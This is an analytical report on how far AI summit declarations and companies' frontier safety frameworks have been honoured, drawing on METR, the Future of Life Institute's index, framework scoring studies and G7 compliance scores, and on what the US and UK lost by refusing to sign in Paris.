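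METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists the published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, the month after the deadline, the list had frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had a framework for AI on its devices, and the other six had published nothing. In November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* still counted eight signatories without a published framework, including all three Chinese ones. Companies that missed the deadline thus seem to have felt little pressure to catch up.

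The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test than METR, checking documents against each part of the commitment, and found that most of the original sixteen had missed at least part of it. Its examples include Meta and xAI, which METR lists as having a framework because it checked only whether a document existed.

Not all of these frameworks resulted from the Seoul commitments. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy dates from that September. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that the Seoul text drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The Seoul commitments probably led to some of the nine others, because they gave companies a public deadline.

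The Paris statement did little to hold companies to that deadline, and RUSI describes them presenting their frameworks in hotels around the city. Most signatories had still published one by the following month. The companies' promise, which named them and set a date, outlasted the host's interest, but the governments' promise on thresholds did not.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices already in its peers' frameworks would have scored 54%.

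This is a severe standard for a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues concede, and it assesses documents rather than behaviour. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who would make the final decision. An outsider then cannot tell whether a company has broken its promise. In the Seoul text, companies likewise agreed to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and recommends outside checks.

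The promise to stop has fared worst. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some now made the pledge depend on what competitors did. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all signed the Seoul commitments.

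The grades are partly opinion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. But anyone can compare an old pledge with a new one, and Stelling and colleagues had already found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification.

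Two years after Seoul, the institute was still asking Z.ai, the Chinese signatory formerly called Zhipu AI, and the French company Mistral to publish a full framework. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That objection concerns the grading more than the missing framework, which Mistral had promised. In November 2026, Mistral nevertheless signed the Paris Declaration, which contains new promises for developers.

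### Projects that the declarations only recorded

The energy observatory mentioned in the 2025 Paris statement is useful, but the statement did not create it. The IEA had already begun a major programme on AI and energy in 2024. Its director, Fatih Birol, announced the observatory in a speech at the summit, and the IEA reported that participants had "welcomed" it, the same verb used in the statement. The agency planned to open the observatory on 10 April 2025 but opened it in June.

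The observatory has interactive tools that show data centres' electricity use by region. It launched with 20 case studies of AI in the energy sector, including one on software that saves heat in Stockholm schools. The IEA's later *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity that year, while total demand grew by 3%. Supporters of environmental clauses wanted figures like these, though no government has to act on them.

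The public-interest AI platform is harder to assess. CSIS listed it among the few concrete actions agreed in Paris, but the statement gave it no budget or deadline, so there is no agreed measure of success. It is also unclear how much the platform has done since.

The New Delhi declaration likewise recorded work already under way. It is unclear how widely the commons or the playbooks are used ten months later. The signatories have no duty to report, and a government that only took note of a playbook did not commit to acting on it.

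### What the G7 scores measure

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto runs the longest-running check on summit promises, and has scored G7 members since 1996. Its *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. Volunteers searched public documents and news reports for what each member did up to 1 June 2026. They gave +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, then converted the averages into percentages. The overall score was 80%, with the United Kingdom at 90% and the United States at 73%.

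Two of the 20 commitments concerned AI directly, and both scored 88% for compliance. The United States and the United Kingdom each fully complied with one and partly with the other. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports average compliance of 92% with four earlier AI commitments and concludes that what G7 leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home".

That conclusion is too strong. The four come from 57 AI commitments between 2018 and 2024, and *G7 France* reports a less impressive average of 74% for a larger sample of 22 commitments on digital subjects, slightly below the G7's average for all subjects. The scores also do not show what governments would have done without the promise, and most rich countries would have helped small firms to adopt AI anyway.

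The wording also affects the scores, as the table shows. The table leaves out one AI commitment from 2023, which scored 100%, and includes a promise on minerals for comparison.

| Summit | What leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote retraining for people at risk of being left out | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" | 100% |
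| Cornwall, 2021 | "aim to rally all partners" around a human-centred approach to AI | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | "develop a roadmap" with minimum criteria for trade in critical minerals | 31% |

A commitment to "continue to explore ways" of doing something is hard to break. The commitment to produce a minerals roadmap, which required a document with specific contents, got the lowest score of all 20 commitments in 2025, and no member fully complied. But the G7 kept another precise commitment from the same summit. Leaders told their ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy by the end of the year, and Kirton records that the ministers produced one at a meeting that began on 30 October.

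Precise wording therefore makes a failure easier to see, but these scores cannot show whether it makes failure less likely. A fair test would compare precise and vague promises of similar difficulty, which neither the G7 scores nor the studies of company frameworks do.

### What refusing cost

Other governments do not seem to have punished the United States or the United Kingdom for refusing to sign in Paris. Four months later, President Trump and Keir Starmer agreed a G7 statement on AI with President Macron and Ursula von der Leyen. One of the G7 summit's commitments was to help developing countries close digital divides "in line with the United Nations Global Digital Compact", the agreement that led to the UN bodies the Paris signatories had supported. The G7 Research Group gave the United States full marks for complying with it. American ministers also helped write the plan on AI and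 energy, for which the IEA held preparatory talks with governments and industry.

Technical co-operation also continued. Just after the summit, RUSI described the British and American institutes' joint work on testing models as ongoing. The British institute dropped bias from its work when it changed its name, but kept the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. In March 2026, Brookings found that the American institute, also renamed, still convened an international network of safety institutes.

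The American institute also kept testing models. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It may have lost some influence at home a month later, when the executive order on early access to models put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave the institute's parent agency only a consultative role. That domestic decision came 16 months after Paris and had no visible connection to the refusal.

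The clearest American loss is the seat on the safety report's panel, but Washington gave that up itself. Refusing may even have strengthened its position in the summit series, since the text from the next host, India, suited it much better, though India had its own reasons for much of the change. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits, citing the lack of tangible results, but the series continued.

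If refusing harmed Britain, it most likely harmed its reputation, as Full Fact warned at the time, but nobody has measured this. France still accepted Britain's signature on the Paris Declaration of November 2026. The experience of these two countries does not show that every country can refuse without serious consequences. According to RUSI, they had the strongest technical expertise on AI security and hosted most of the companies trying to build human-level AI, so other governments needed them. A small country that refused would have less to offer afterwards.

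### Empty words or an agenda?

Sceptics think declarations are empty because governments and companies do only what they would have done anyway. The observatory, the New Delhi playbooks and the retreat from pledges to pause fit this view. Others think declarations set an agenda by giving officials a task and outsiders a text to quote. The safety report and the company frameworks support this view.

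The frameworks began as three companies' own policies, became an international promise in Seoul, and are now a legal requirement in some places. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies which sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must now give European officials a framework, and that California requires large developers to publish one. The Future of Life Institute also includes the Seoul commitments among the indicators it uses to grade companies. METR's idea and the early policies came before the Seoul text, but the text spread frameworks to companies that might not otherwise have written one.

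Declarations have been much worse at keeping a subject on the agenda. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments that G7 leaders made in 2018 (about 88%) dealt with risks, compared with about 17% of those in their 2025 AI statement. Donald Trump was US president in both years. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 summit missed an opportunity for progress on global AI governance* notes that the 2025 summit mostly left out the governance of leading models, although the G7 had pioneered voluntary guidelines for them. Governments that had written about safety in 2023 and 2024 were free to stop, and such wording returned in late 2026 after new warnings from inside AI companies.

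The evidence favours the agenda-setting view for clauses that require a specific party to produce something, especially by a fixed date. The sceptics' view fits better for clauses that welcome or take note of a project, and for promises to give up something valuable. A company that stops work on a model alone may lose its market to a rival that continues. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive spoke in favour of a possible pause in 2026 only on condition that competitors in several countries stopped at the same time.

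A law could remove that problem within one country, but the laws so far rely partly on the companies' own wording. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company whose framework says it "may consider" a pause is unlikely to be fined for not pausing, so the threat of a fine could encourage vaguer frameworks.
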